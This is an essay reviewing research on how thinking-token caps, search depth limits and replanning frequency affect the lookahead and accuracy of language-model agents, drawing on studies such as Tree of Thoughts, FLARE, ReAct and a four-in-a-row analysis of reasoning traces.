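A tight token cap can sharply reduce accuracy by cutting off responses before they finish. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking on and off, under the same output cap. At 256 tokens, the model solved 87.5% of the problems without thinking and 18.0% with it. The cap cut off 98.6% of the responses with thinking, and the few that finished were all correct. At 512 tokens, the model solved 93.1% without thinking and 56.9% with it. Accuracy with thinking caught up only at 2,048 tokens.

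They break down the accuracy with thinking as follows:

$$\text{accuracy} = F\,\alpha_c + (1 - F)\,\alpha_t$$

*F* is the share of responses that finish within the cap, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those responses, and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of those the cap cuts off. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished and 99.0% of them were correct, while 31.8% of the rest were correct, which gives the overall accuracy of 56.9%. To score an interrupted response, a program looked for a marked answer in the unfinished text and otherwise took the last number. Responses to easier problems probably finish sooner, so the interrupted ones wouldn't necessarily have reached 99% with more tokens, but the interruption clearly accounts for much of the loss.

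Token limits can lower larger models' scores more. With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% without thinking and 18.4% with it, because it writes longer chains of thought and only 0.7% of them finished. A developer who used such a limit to make an agent plan less far ahead would mostly get one that stops before it finishes reasoning, and a coding agent might then make no tool call.

Nie and colleagues recover some of the loss by giving the reasoning and the answer separate budgets. When the reasoning hits its limit, a second pass reads the unfinished text and writes an answer. Their method also answers easy questions without thinking. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, it scored 74.0% with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking under a cap of the same size.

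Turning thinking off doesn't stop a model from reasoning in its answer, either. With thinking off and a 256-token cap, answers averaged 146 tokens, enough for several lines of working before the final number. An agent with no thinking budget can likewise plan in its ordinary output.

A larger thinking budget also doesn't steadily improve accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, kept adding "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models to make them think longer. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The models' answers became more variable as the forced thinking went on. Using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts and taking the most common answer worked better.

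In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy rose less steadily. They also used "Wait", but to enforce a minimum length. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME24 problems with no thinking, 63% with a minimum of 6,000 tokens, 53% with a minimum of 10,000, 73% with 20,000 and 67% with 24,000. Each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points on this test, so some of the rises and falls may be due to chance.

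These results make more sense if models often use the extra tokens for something other than looking further ahead. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote down the correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. A smaller budget would have cut some of this exploration without shortening the plan.

Maths problems have no opponents, teammates or changing surroundings, so they are a poor stand-in for an agent's work. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, tested thinking budgets in a game where three agents, all running the same model, have to defuse a simulated bomb. One agent can see the bomb but can't hear. Another has the manual but can communicate only by gestures, and the agent that cuts the wires can't see. A wrong action ends the game, and so does running out of rounds. They played 216 games with Qwen-3.8-Flash at each of three settings:

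| Thinking | Games won | Lost by a wrong action | Lost by running out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 44 (20.4%) | 97 | 75 |
| Capped at 4,096 tokens | 66 (30.6%) | 109 | 41 |
| Uncapped | 129 (59.7%) | 27 | 60 |

The capped teams made more fatal mistakes than the teams with thinking off, but they also acted more often. Games in which nobody attempted any action fell from 71 with thinking off to 36 under the cap. Among games that ended in either a win or a wrong action, wins made up 31% with thinking off, 38% with capped thinking and 83% with uncapped thinking. Capped thinking seems to have made the teams much more likely to act and slightly more accurate when they did. Accuracy improved greatly only when Li and colleagues removed the cap.

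The difference was largest on the hardest puzzles, where a team often has to take several correct actions while the bomb changes. Teams won 8.3% of these with thinking off, 12.5% with capped thinking and 50.0% with uncapped thinking. The cap could have produced this pattern by shortening the agents' foresight or by leaving them too little room to work out what a teammate's gestures meant, and the scores alone can't separate these explanations. Communication failures caused about 60% of the losses across the seven models in the main experiment.

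### Whether a thinking cap limits lookahead

The argument that caps shorten foresight assumes that a cap limits how many future steps the agent works out before it acts. A cap on thinking tokens sets only a loose ceiling on that number. If a program enforces a cap of *N* tokens and the agent needs at least *k* tokens to write out a step, the agent can write out at most *N*/*k* steps in its thinking on one turn. With 4,096 tokens and 10 tokens a step, as in the Hanoi lists, the ceiling is 409 steps, and few agents have any reason to plan that many commands one by one. An effort level sets no such ceiling, and a requested length sets one only as far as the model complies.

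The limit on thinking tokens also resets every turn. If the agent moving the shop's website gets 4,000 thinking tokens per command, it can write 240,000 over its 60 commands. Some Claude models keep their earlier thinking in the context.

These experiments measured accuracy. None of them varied a cap and counted the future actions in the reasoning, which would directly test whether caps shorten plans. A capped model can also lose accuracy because it checks less, considers fewer alternatives, or never reaches the answer. Shorter plans may well cause some of the loss, but accuracy scores don't show how many steps were lost.

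A hard cap can cut off the later steps of a plan if the agent plans forwards from its next command, or the earlier steps if it plans backwards from a goal. For example, an agent planning backwards from the December sale might write down the sale date, the week it needs for load tests and the certificate it must renew before then. Its reasoning would cover two months, but it could hit the cap before working out its next command.

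## Limits on search depth, and whether models use the lookahead they write

A search program can limit lookahead more directly than a thinking budget because it counts steps instead of tokens. A language model suggests and rates next steps, while ordinary code decides which ones to explore further and stops at a depth set by the developer. The depth limit controls the number of steps, but not how much of the future each step covers or whether a model acts on the later steps it writes down.

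### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, introduced a well-known program of this kind. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Every solution takes three operations, because each operation replaces two numbers with one. The search has one round per operation, and in each round the program does the following:

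1. It prompts the model to propose several next operations for every partial solution it has kept. One proposal for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. It prompts the model to rate whether the remaining numbers can make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and collects three ratings for each candidate.
3. It keeps the five candidates with the best ratings and drops the rest.

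Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard games in May 2023. It solved 4.0% of them with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the search. About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first operation. Even when they sampled 100 chains of thought per game and counted the game as solved if any was correct, the success rate was 49%. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) reimplements the method and still uses the same game.

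The search did better than the chains of thought because it compared alternatives, not because it looked further ahead. A complete solution takes three operations, so stopping the search after three rounds cut nothing off, and the chains of thought also wrote out three operations. When the search kept one candidate per round instead of five, it solved 45% of the games at the same depth.

The ratings also include a guess about later rounds. The prompt encourages the model to try a few continuations, so it can rate 5, 5 and 14 as "sure" because 5 + 5 + 14 = 24. It can reject 1, 2 and 3 as too small without trying any continuations. If a developer stopped the search after one operation, the choice would still depend on a guess about the other two, much as a receding-horizon controller relies on its terminal cost.

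Such guesses can be wrong. Yao and colleagues also ran the search on small crosswords, where the program abandons a partial solution if the model judges that some remaining word can't fit. GPT-4 made mistakes in these judgments, such as taking the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the search found the correct solution to four of the 20 puzzles, including three that the normal search couldn't solve within its limit of 100 steps. But the search did worse overall without pruning, so the model's judgments were still useful.

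A depth limit caps the number of "thoughts", the program's name for its steps, which vary widely in size. A thought is a single word in the crosswords but a plan for a four-paragraph passage in a creative writing task. The search in the writing task is only two levels deep. The model writes five plans and votes for the best, then writes five passages from that plan and votes again.

### The case that lookahead is necessary

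Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that step-by-step reasoning isn't planning at all. They model it as a step-wise greedy policy, which gives every available action a score and takes the one with the highest:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a)$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an available action, and $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is the score, which might reflect how plausible the action looks as a next step. The agent doesn't simulate what would happen after the action.

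Wang and colleagues' first proof can be restated with two doors. If the score favours door A, they construct a world in which door A leads to nothing and door B leads to a prize of *M* one step later. The greedy agent opens door A and misses the prize. Because *M* can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how much the agent can lose.

Beam search, which keeps the *B* highest-scoring partial plans instead of one, has the same weakness. For a beam of eight, Wang and colleagues would add nine worthless doors that all score higher than the good one. Worthless doors then fill all eight places, and the search drops the good door before reaching the prize.

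An agent that simulates one step past each door includes the prize in its sum of rewards and chooses correctly. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, though the agent adds two rewards, one for opening the door and one for the next step. Its lookahead depth is two when counted the same way as for the planners at the doors.

Looking further ahead helps, but any fixed limit leaves room for the same failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that adds up the next *k* rewards and treats all later ones as zero. They put it in a world of *H* steps made up of a series of forks. Both branches of each fork pay nothing for *k* steps. On the next step, the good branch pays $R_{\max}$, the largest reward available in one step, and the bad branch pays nothing. The branches look identical from the fork, so the agent breaks the tie with its score, which favours the bad branch every time.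 Compared with the best possible agent, it loses

$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a world of 61 steps, it misses 12 rewards with *k* = 4, six with *k* = 9 and three with *k* = 19. Replanning after every step doesn't help, because the reward comes into view only after the agent has left the fork.

These are worst cases that all depend on a bad score. The proofs start with a score and construct a world in which it misleads the agent, and Wang and colleagues explicitly don't assume that the score reflects future rewards. If the score reflected them accurately, a greedy agent would choose correctly at every fork without any lookahead, like the one-step planner that had learned a value of 10 for door B. A trained model's score is probably somewhere between misleading and accurate. A language model's training text includes many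 accounts of people who skipped a backup and regretted it, so the model may favour making one without simulating a disk failure.

Wang and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, that chain-of-thought reasoning is greedy. In practice, an agent can work through several later steps in its chain of thought before choosing an action, and if it uses those steps to choose, it isn't following the greedy rule.

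### Traps in a knowledge graph

To test these ideas, Wang and colleagues used questions about a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as people and places. The agent starts at an entity from the question and follows one link at a time towards the answer. The researchers made sure the part of the graph available to the agent always contained a valid route, so missing data couldn't cause a failure.

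The experiment compared a greedy agent, beam search with eight partial routes, a lookahead agent that simulated two steps for each candidate link, and a new method called FLARE. In FLARE, a language model first narrows the options to at most eight links. The program then simulates 16 routes of up to three steps, and a language model scores whole routes by comparing them with each other. The program averages the scores of the routes that start with each link, and the agent follows the link with the best average. The agent then plans again, so FLARE is a form of receding-horizon control.

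| Method | Correct on complex questions | Correct on simpler questions | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The accuracy figures are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks. A trap is a first link that scores near the top but leads somewhere much worse than another available link, for instance to a part of the graph with no route to the answer. Wang and colleagues identified the traps from the graph, without running an agent. The methods did equally well when they were all forced to start with a correct link, and all of them failed when forced to start with a trap.

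This is good evidence that early mistakes caused most of the difference between the methods. It doesn't show how common such mistakes would be elsewhere, because a trap is by definition a place where the score is misleading. Beam search took more traps than the greedy agent but still answered more questions correctly, perhaps because it recovered from errors about twice as often.

It is hard to say how much of FLARE's advantage comes from depth, because FLARE simulates one more step than the lookahead agent but also tries more routes and judges each one as a whole. When Wang and colleagues let it consider all available links instead of at most eight, with the depth limit still at three, its accuracy with a small Llama model fell from 74.9% to 69.5%. Regaining the lost accuracy took nearly three times as many tokens as the full method. The language model's selection of links therefore mattered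 a lot, even though it added no lookahead steps.

The tasks are also short for a study of long-horizon planning. The complex questions typically take two to four links, so a three-step search covers most or all of the route. The experiment therefore mainly compares little or no lookahead with nearly complete lookahead, and it can't show how a three-step limit would affect an agent that has to run 60 commands.

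On ALFWorld, the household game, FLARE raised a ReAct agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task in the 200 that Wang and colleagues sampled. They describe this kind of training as planning in advance and storing the result in the model's weights. The similar scores suggest that training can sometimes replace explicit search, although they say the trained agent still has a partial form of lookahead.

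### Fixed and adaptive depth

Predictive-Decoding, which applies predictive control to a model's next tokens, looks ahead by a set length. The model drafts several continuations of that length, and the method favours next steps whose continuations have the highest overall probability under the model. This lets later text influence an earlier choice, but the continuations are still judged by the model's own probabilities.

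In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses how many steps to look ahead before each action. This number, *K*, ranges from zero to a maximum set by the developer. A world model, a language model trained to predict how the environment responds, then simulates *K* steps, and the agent reads the simulation before it acts. If *K* = 0, the agent acts immediately. One version of the method prompts the agent to choose *K*, and another trains it to choose through reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for each step of lookahead.

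With Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, the prompted version completed 41.4% of the tasks, compared with 19.3% for ReAct. The trained version completed 88.6%, compared with 70.7% for an agent trained only to imitate expert runs. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the trained version's score fell to 71.4%. That stage trained the choice of *K* and the choice of actions together, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of using lookahead better.

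When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of steps the agent simulated (*K*), its success rate peaked at three steps and then declined. The world model's predictions became less accurate with every simulated step, so a longer simulation gave the agent more false information. The agent succeeded more often and used fewer tokens when it chose *K* separately for each action, and it tended to choose larger values in environments with longer tasks.

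A depth limit affects such an agent only when it is lower than the depth the agent would otherwise choose. If the agent rarely looks more than three steps ahead, lowering the maximum from ten to five will change very little. Lowering it to one could hurt, although even at *K* = 0 the agent keeps everything it learned from the expert runs.

### Four-in-a-row

In these methods, a program manages the simulated future. Without such a program, a reasoning model writes its lookahead into an ordinary chain of thought, and nothing guarantees that the later steps influence its choice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a board game in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They chose the game partly because models are less likely to have seen it in training than chess or Go. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4 ×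 9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins.

Chen and colleagues ran a tournament of 27 models, counting some models twice at different effort levels, and every pair played four games. Only 14 of the 27 provided their full reasoning, which gave 9,696 traces to analyse. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. For 140 traces, a person also wrote out the tree. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of these and the entire tree right in 75.0%, and most of its errors were small.

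The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies, depending on the model, with a mean of 1.78. A ply is one move by one player, so a typical model considered its own move and often one reply. Earlier research inferred that people playing the same game looked four to six plies ahead, and that better players looked further.

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The clearest comparison is between GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at medium and high effort, because only the effort setting differed. At high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often, though the larger trees may not fully explain the extra wins. Unlike the experiments on thinking budgets, this one counted the moves the model considered.

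Across models, the win rate was related to the number of first moves a model considered. Once Chen and colleagues took this number into account, search depth didn't help predict the win rate. This result is rather fragile, because it comes from only 14 models and those with wider search trees also tended to have deeper ones.

### Did the later moves affect the choice?

Chen and colleagues next tried to predict each model's moves from its trees. They gave every position a score, *h*, based on how close each player's pieces were to the centre and how many lines each player could still complete. They then compared several ways of using the scores. A full-tree rule scores the last positions in the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best move available. A myopic rule scores only the position right after the model's own move. A third rule mixes the two. When the opponent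 is next to move, it gives a position the value

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where *s'* is a position that the opponent's reply could lead to, and γ is the weight on what comes later. When the model itself is next to move, the rule uses the maximum instead of the minimum. With γ = 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree rule.

Suppose a model has written down two moves and one reply to each. Move A leads to a position that scores 3, but the reply lowers the score to −5. Move B leads to a position that scores 1, and the reply lowers it to 0.

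| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.79 | A |
| 0.44 | −0.52 | 0.56 | B |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | B |

The myopic rule predicted the actual moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the myopic rule on 1,236 turns and the full-tree rule on 512. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model, meaning that the models mostly chose moves as if they hadn't written down any replies and counter-replies.

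A second analysis, which used a more general way of scoring positions, weakens this result a little. The best-fitting γ was zero for ten models, but it was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the example above, a weight of 0.44 would change the choice from A to B. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all of them, but some of these models probably made some use of the later moves.

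Even the myopic rule includes some foresight, because it scores a position badly when the opponent has three in a row beside an open square, without working out the next move. A model that has learned to recognise such patterns can therefore block a winning move that it never wrote down. Chen and colleagues found that models whose choices gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

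Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had each one choose again from the edited text, with almost no room for new reasoning. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't simply copy them. The table gives the share of turns on which each of the three models changed its move:

| Analysis removed along with the final decision | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
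|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| The longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move, except paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies also kept | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

When Chen and colleagues removed the analysis of the chosen move, the choice often changed. Putting back the paragraphs about first moves eliminated almost all of this effect. Restoring the paragraphs about replies made hardly any further difference.

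Deleting the replies in this experiment doesn't undo their influence on the text that remains. A paragraph that mentions only the first move can contain a verdict, such as "the centre square looks strong", that the model reached after working through several replies. The edit shows that the model's final choice no longer depends on the deeper text, but that text may have shaped an earlier verdict. The comparison of prediction rules doesn't have this problem, since a verdict based on the replies should have made the full-tree rule fit better. However, the comparison depends on a scoring formula that may not match how the models judge positions.

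A more direct check would be a sensitivity test using pairs of positions where the same first move looks equally good but loses by force three plies later in only one.

The comparison with people also needs care, because Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from their text, whereas the earlier research inferred people's trees by fitting a model of search to their moves. The human figure therefore includes unspoken lookahead, while the models' figure leaves out any lookahead they didn't write down. All the evidence comes from one game, and the 14 models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the tournament, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues couldn't analyse them in the same way.

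Chen and colleagues suggest that a model might write down later moves and then neglect them because it cannot carry a value back through a long stretch of text, because it has learned to respond to visible threats instead, or because it has learned that its predictions of distant positions are unreliable. The last explanation fits the results of Liu and colleagues, whose agent did worse when it looked more than three steps ahead with an increasingly inaccurate world model. If that explanation is correct, it makes sense for a model that often loses track of the board to neglect the later moves.

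### What a depth limit changes

In search programs, a depth limit does cap how many future steps the agent works out, at least in the units that the program counts. How much the limit affects behaviour depends on what turns the simulated future into a choice. In FLARE, code does this by calculating the value of each first link from the simulated routes, so cutting the routes from three steps to one would directly change which outcomes count. The effect would be smaller if the language model that scores the routes could guess how they continue.

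In an ordinary chain of thought, the model itself has to connect the lookahead it writes to the move it chooses. If the results from four-in-a-row are right, a rule that stopped these models from writing anything beyond their own next move would remove a lot of text but change few of their choices. Later consequences would have little influence on the action, as expected if caps shorten foresight, but this was already true without the limit. A developer who saw the shorter reasoning and concluded that the limit had made the model short-sighted would therefore be wrong.

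## Replanning after every observation

A depth limit restricts how many steps ahead a search program works out. The ordinary agent loop has no such limit. Like a receding-horizon controller, it makes a new choice after every action, but this does not necessarily make the agent short-sighted.

### One action at a time

The loop that most agents use resembles the one Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described for getting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. At step *t*, the agent's context is

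$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. ReAct adds a second kind of action, which is to write a piece of text called a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It joins the context, and the model reads it before choosing its next action.

Suppose a ReAct agent has to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. It has the three tools that Yao and colleagues provided for answering questions using Wikipedia: one returns the first five sentences of an article, another finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third submits an answer. The agent's first thought might be to find Instagram's parent company, then that company's headcount, then Google's. It searches for Instagram, and the observation names Meta as the owner. Its second thought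 is to read about Meta, so it opens that article. The first five sentences don't mention employees, so its third thought is to look for "employees" further down. It continues like this until it has both numbers and can answer.

The agent committed to only one action at a time, but its lookahead varied. Its first thought covered the whole task, while its third concerned only the next command. ReAct allows both, and Yao and colleagues include plans such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z" among the uses of a thought. In tasks with many actions, such as the household game ALFWorld, they let the model decide when to write a thought. An agent that can replan after every observation may therefore rarely write a plan.

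Frequent observations helped with facts more than with reasoning. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. They examined 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from a chain of thought without access to Wikipedia. Invented facts or reasoning steps caused 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for the chain of thought. In some of these, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Overall accuracy was similar, at 27.4% for ReAct and 29.4% for the chain of thought.

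The thoughts also may not guide the actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in tasks like ALFWorld to the worked examples in its prompt, which closely resemble the agent's task. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt performance. An agent that mainly imitates its examples isn't replanning at each step, even if it writes a thought before every action. The finding may not apply to agents like Codex, whose prompts start from instructions and tool descriptions.

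### Why a new plan can continue the old one

In theory, an agent can replan at every step without losing any foresight. Suppose it has found the best plan for an entire task, takes the first action, and ends up in exactly the state it predicted. The rest of its plan is then still the best way to continue, although another may be equally good. Control theorists call this the principle of optimality. If a better continuation existed, the first action followed by that continuation would have beaten the original plan, which was already the best one.

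The 5-step planner at the two doors behaves this way. It opens door B because of the prize on the fifth step. One step later, the prize is four steps away and still inside its window, so it keeps going. It plans five times and takes the same actions it would have taken if it had planned only once.

The argument assumes that the goal stays the same, the predictions are accurate and the window reaches the end of the task. If a prediction is wrong, the new plan should differ from the old one, which is the main reason to replan. The more surprising failures occur when every prediction is right but the window is too short.

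### A payoff that keeps growing

Imagine a payoff that a planner can collect only once. It is worth 5 on the next step, 6 on the step after that and 7 on the third, and it keeps growing by 1 with every step. A planner with a 3-step window makes a new plan before each action:

| Step | Payoffs in the window | Best plan | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7 | Wait, wait, collect 7 | Wait |
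| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | Wait, wait, collect 8 | Wait |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | Wait, wait, collect 9 | Wait |
| 100 | 104, 105, 106 | Wait, wait, collect 106 | Wait |

Every plan includes collecting the payoff, yet the planner never collects it. A longer window doesn't help, because a 50-step planner always schedules collection for the fiftieth step and so never reaches it. With a longer commitment length, the three-step planner would carry out its whole plan before replanning and collect 7 on the third step.

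Knowing the final step also solves the problem. If the planner knows that step 10 is the last, its window stops moving forward once it reaches step 10, so the planner waits until step 10 and collects 14, the largest payoff available. If the planner doesn't know that step 10 is the last, it gets nothing.

Discounting later rewards has a similar effect. With a discount factor of γ, collecting *p* now is better than waiting one step for *p* + 1 when

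$$p > \gamma(p+1), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 9, so the planner collects when the payoff reaches 10, if not one step earlier.

The planner fails because it postpones collecting the payoff every time it replans, even though the payoff is always within its planning window. A research agent could do the same if it decided on every turn to read one more article and then write its report. Unlike the planner, it might still have its earlier thoughts in its context and could see that it had already postponed the report ten times.

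### How often to plan

Planning at every step can also make an agent erratic. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested this by having Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. Some agents never wrote a plan, some wrote one at fixed intervals, and some wrote one before every action.

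At each planning step, the agent received a prompt to write a high-level plan for completing the task. The experiment therefore varied how often the agent planned but kept the requested lookahead the same. Between plans, the agent chose one action at a time with its latest plan in its context.

| When the agent planned | Average score | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
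| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and the agent lost most of the benefit. The differences in score are fairly small, but results from a second game may help explain them. In this game, the agent searches a network for a target but can see only the part around it. Agents that planned at every step were the most likely to return to the place they had just left, and they found the target less often than agents that planned less frequently. Agents that never planned also doubled back often.

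Paglieri and colleagues think that frequent replanning causes instability when the plans are poor, because each new plan may contradict the last. In an extreme example, an agent stands in the middle of a hallway with an exit four steps away at each end, and it picks a direction at random whenever it plans. If it plans every four steps, it gets out in four steps. On average, it needs eight if it plans every two steps and 16 if it plans at every step. A perfect planner would keep going in the same direction, because one exit is closer after the first step. But a language model samples each plan afresh, so it could change direction even when nothing new has happened.

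The best planning frequency depended on the model and the game. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse in Crafter the more it planned. In the network game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, but this was partly a formatting problem, because it confused the marker for a plan with the markers it uses for its own thinking.

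Asking a model to plan "only when necessary" didn't work well either, because models mostly planned always or never. Paglieri and colleagues instead trained the 8B model to decide when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which had planned at intervals of two to 12 steps, and then practised with reinforcement learning. The trained agent scored 0.387, slightly more than the 70B model's best result, and wrote only 1,714 tokens on average. An agent trained in the same two stages but without plans scored 0.298. Reinforcement learning alone did not teach useful planning. Without the imitation stage, an agent that could plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of one that never planned.

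The trained agent didn't follow every plan to the end. Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to judge the plans, and it classed 20% as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The plans still guided the agent's actions. When a person wrote them, the agent finished the game by collecting a diamond, which no agent managed on its own, but it took about 20 attempts.

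Another version of the training penalized the agent for every token it used to plan. The agent planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent stores some of its planning in its weights and no longer needs to write it out. If so, counting written plans would underestimate how much such an agent takes the future into account.

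### A full plan or one call at a time

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that write one tool call at a time with agents that write a complete plan before they start. The question about Google and Instagram comes from this paper, and a full plan for it has four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company and compare the headcounts. The harness runs the calls and goes back to the model only if one fails, in which case the model writes a new plan for the remaining steps.

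Otani and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions about databases and Wikipedia articles. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than four percentage points. The table gives two typical results and two of the three exceptions:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, one call at a time | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, one call at a time |
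|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | KQA Pro (database) | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GPT-5-mini | HotpotQA (articles) | 60.5% | 59.3% | 29,062 | 51,442 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | GrailQA (database) | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| Qwen3-235B | HotpotQA (articles) | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Otani and colleagues report that agents used two to three times fewer tokens overall when they wrote full plans. Most of the reduction is in input tokens, because an agent that writes one call at a time rereads its whole context before each call. With full plans, GPT-5-mini also wrote fewer tokens, but the other three models wrote more.

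The two methods differ in both lookahead depth and commitment length, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does offer a rough test of foresight. If writing one call at a time made an agent short-sighted, it should fall further behind on questions that require a longer chain of dependent calls. Otani and colleagues checked this in 12 combinations of model and question type. Both methods did worse on longer chains, but the one-call agents declined significantly more in only two of the 12.

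However, an agent can recover from mistakes on these questions, because a useless search uses up only one of its 30 allowed calls and doesn't put the answer out of reach. But in the knowledge-graph experiments by Wang and colleagues, the agent often couldn't recover from a bad first link. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and say that step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore.

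Gemini-3-Flash did much worse on some question sets when it wrote one call at a time, apparently because it often got stuck. On the HotpotQA questions, it repeated a call with the same arguments in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% when it wrote full plans. When the search tool returned only one document per query and failures became more common, the shares rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. It repeated calls even after the tool had reported that they failed, a pattern much like the loops Yao and colleagues observed in 2022. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a plan all the way to the goal makes the model more likely to change its approach.

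### Replanning and lookahead together

Some agents explicitly follow the receding-horizon design, including an early example, RAFA, from *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), and the later FLARE. *ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) applies the same idea to reasoning. It prompts a model to list the intermediate questions it needs to answer to solve a problem. The model answers the first new question on the list, discards the others and writes a new list that takes the answer into account. It does this for up to ten steps on six separate paths. The model also predicts the final answer after every step, and the method returns the most common prediction.

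Ahmadnia and Caragea compared the full method with two reduced versions. One writes a single list of questions and answers them in order, without replanning. The other writes only the next question each time, without looking further ahead. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models on murder mysteries, questions that combine several facts, and letter puzzles, with a column for each of three ways of prompting for the final answer.

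| Version | No special instruction | "Think step by step" | "Devise a plan" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without replanning | 59.0% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| Without lookahead | 60.8% | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Full method | 62.7% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

The full method did best on average, but the gains can't be credited to replanning or lookahead alone, because the reduced versions also differ from it in other ways. The version without replanning stops when its list runs out. On the questions that combine several facts, it answered about three questions per path, compared with about seven for the full method, so it had fewer predictions to vote on. The version without lookahead almost always continued for ten steps but repeated itself, with fewer than six different questions per path. Ahmadnia and Caragea acknowledge that both versions replace the step that selects a new question, and present the results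 as support for the combined design.

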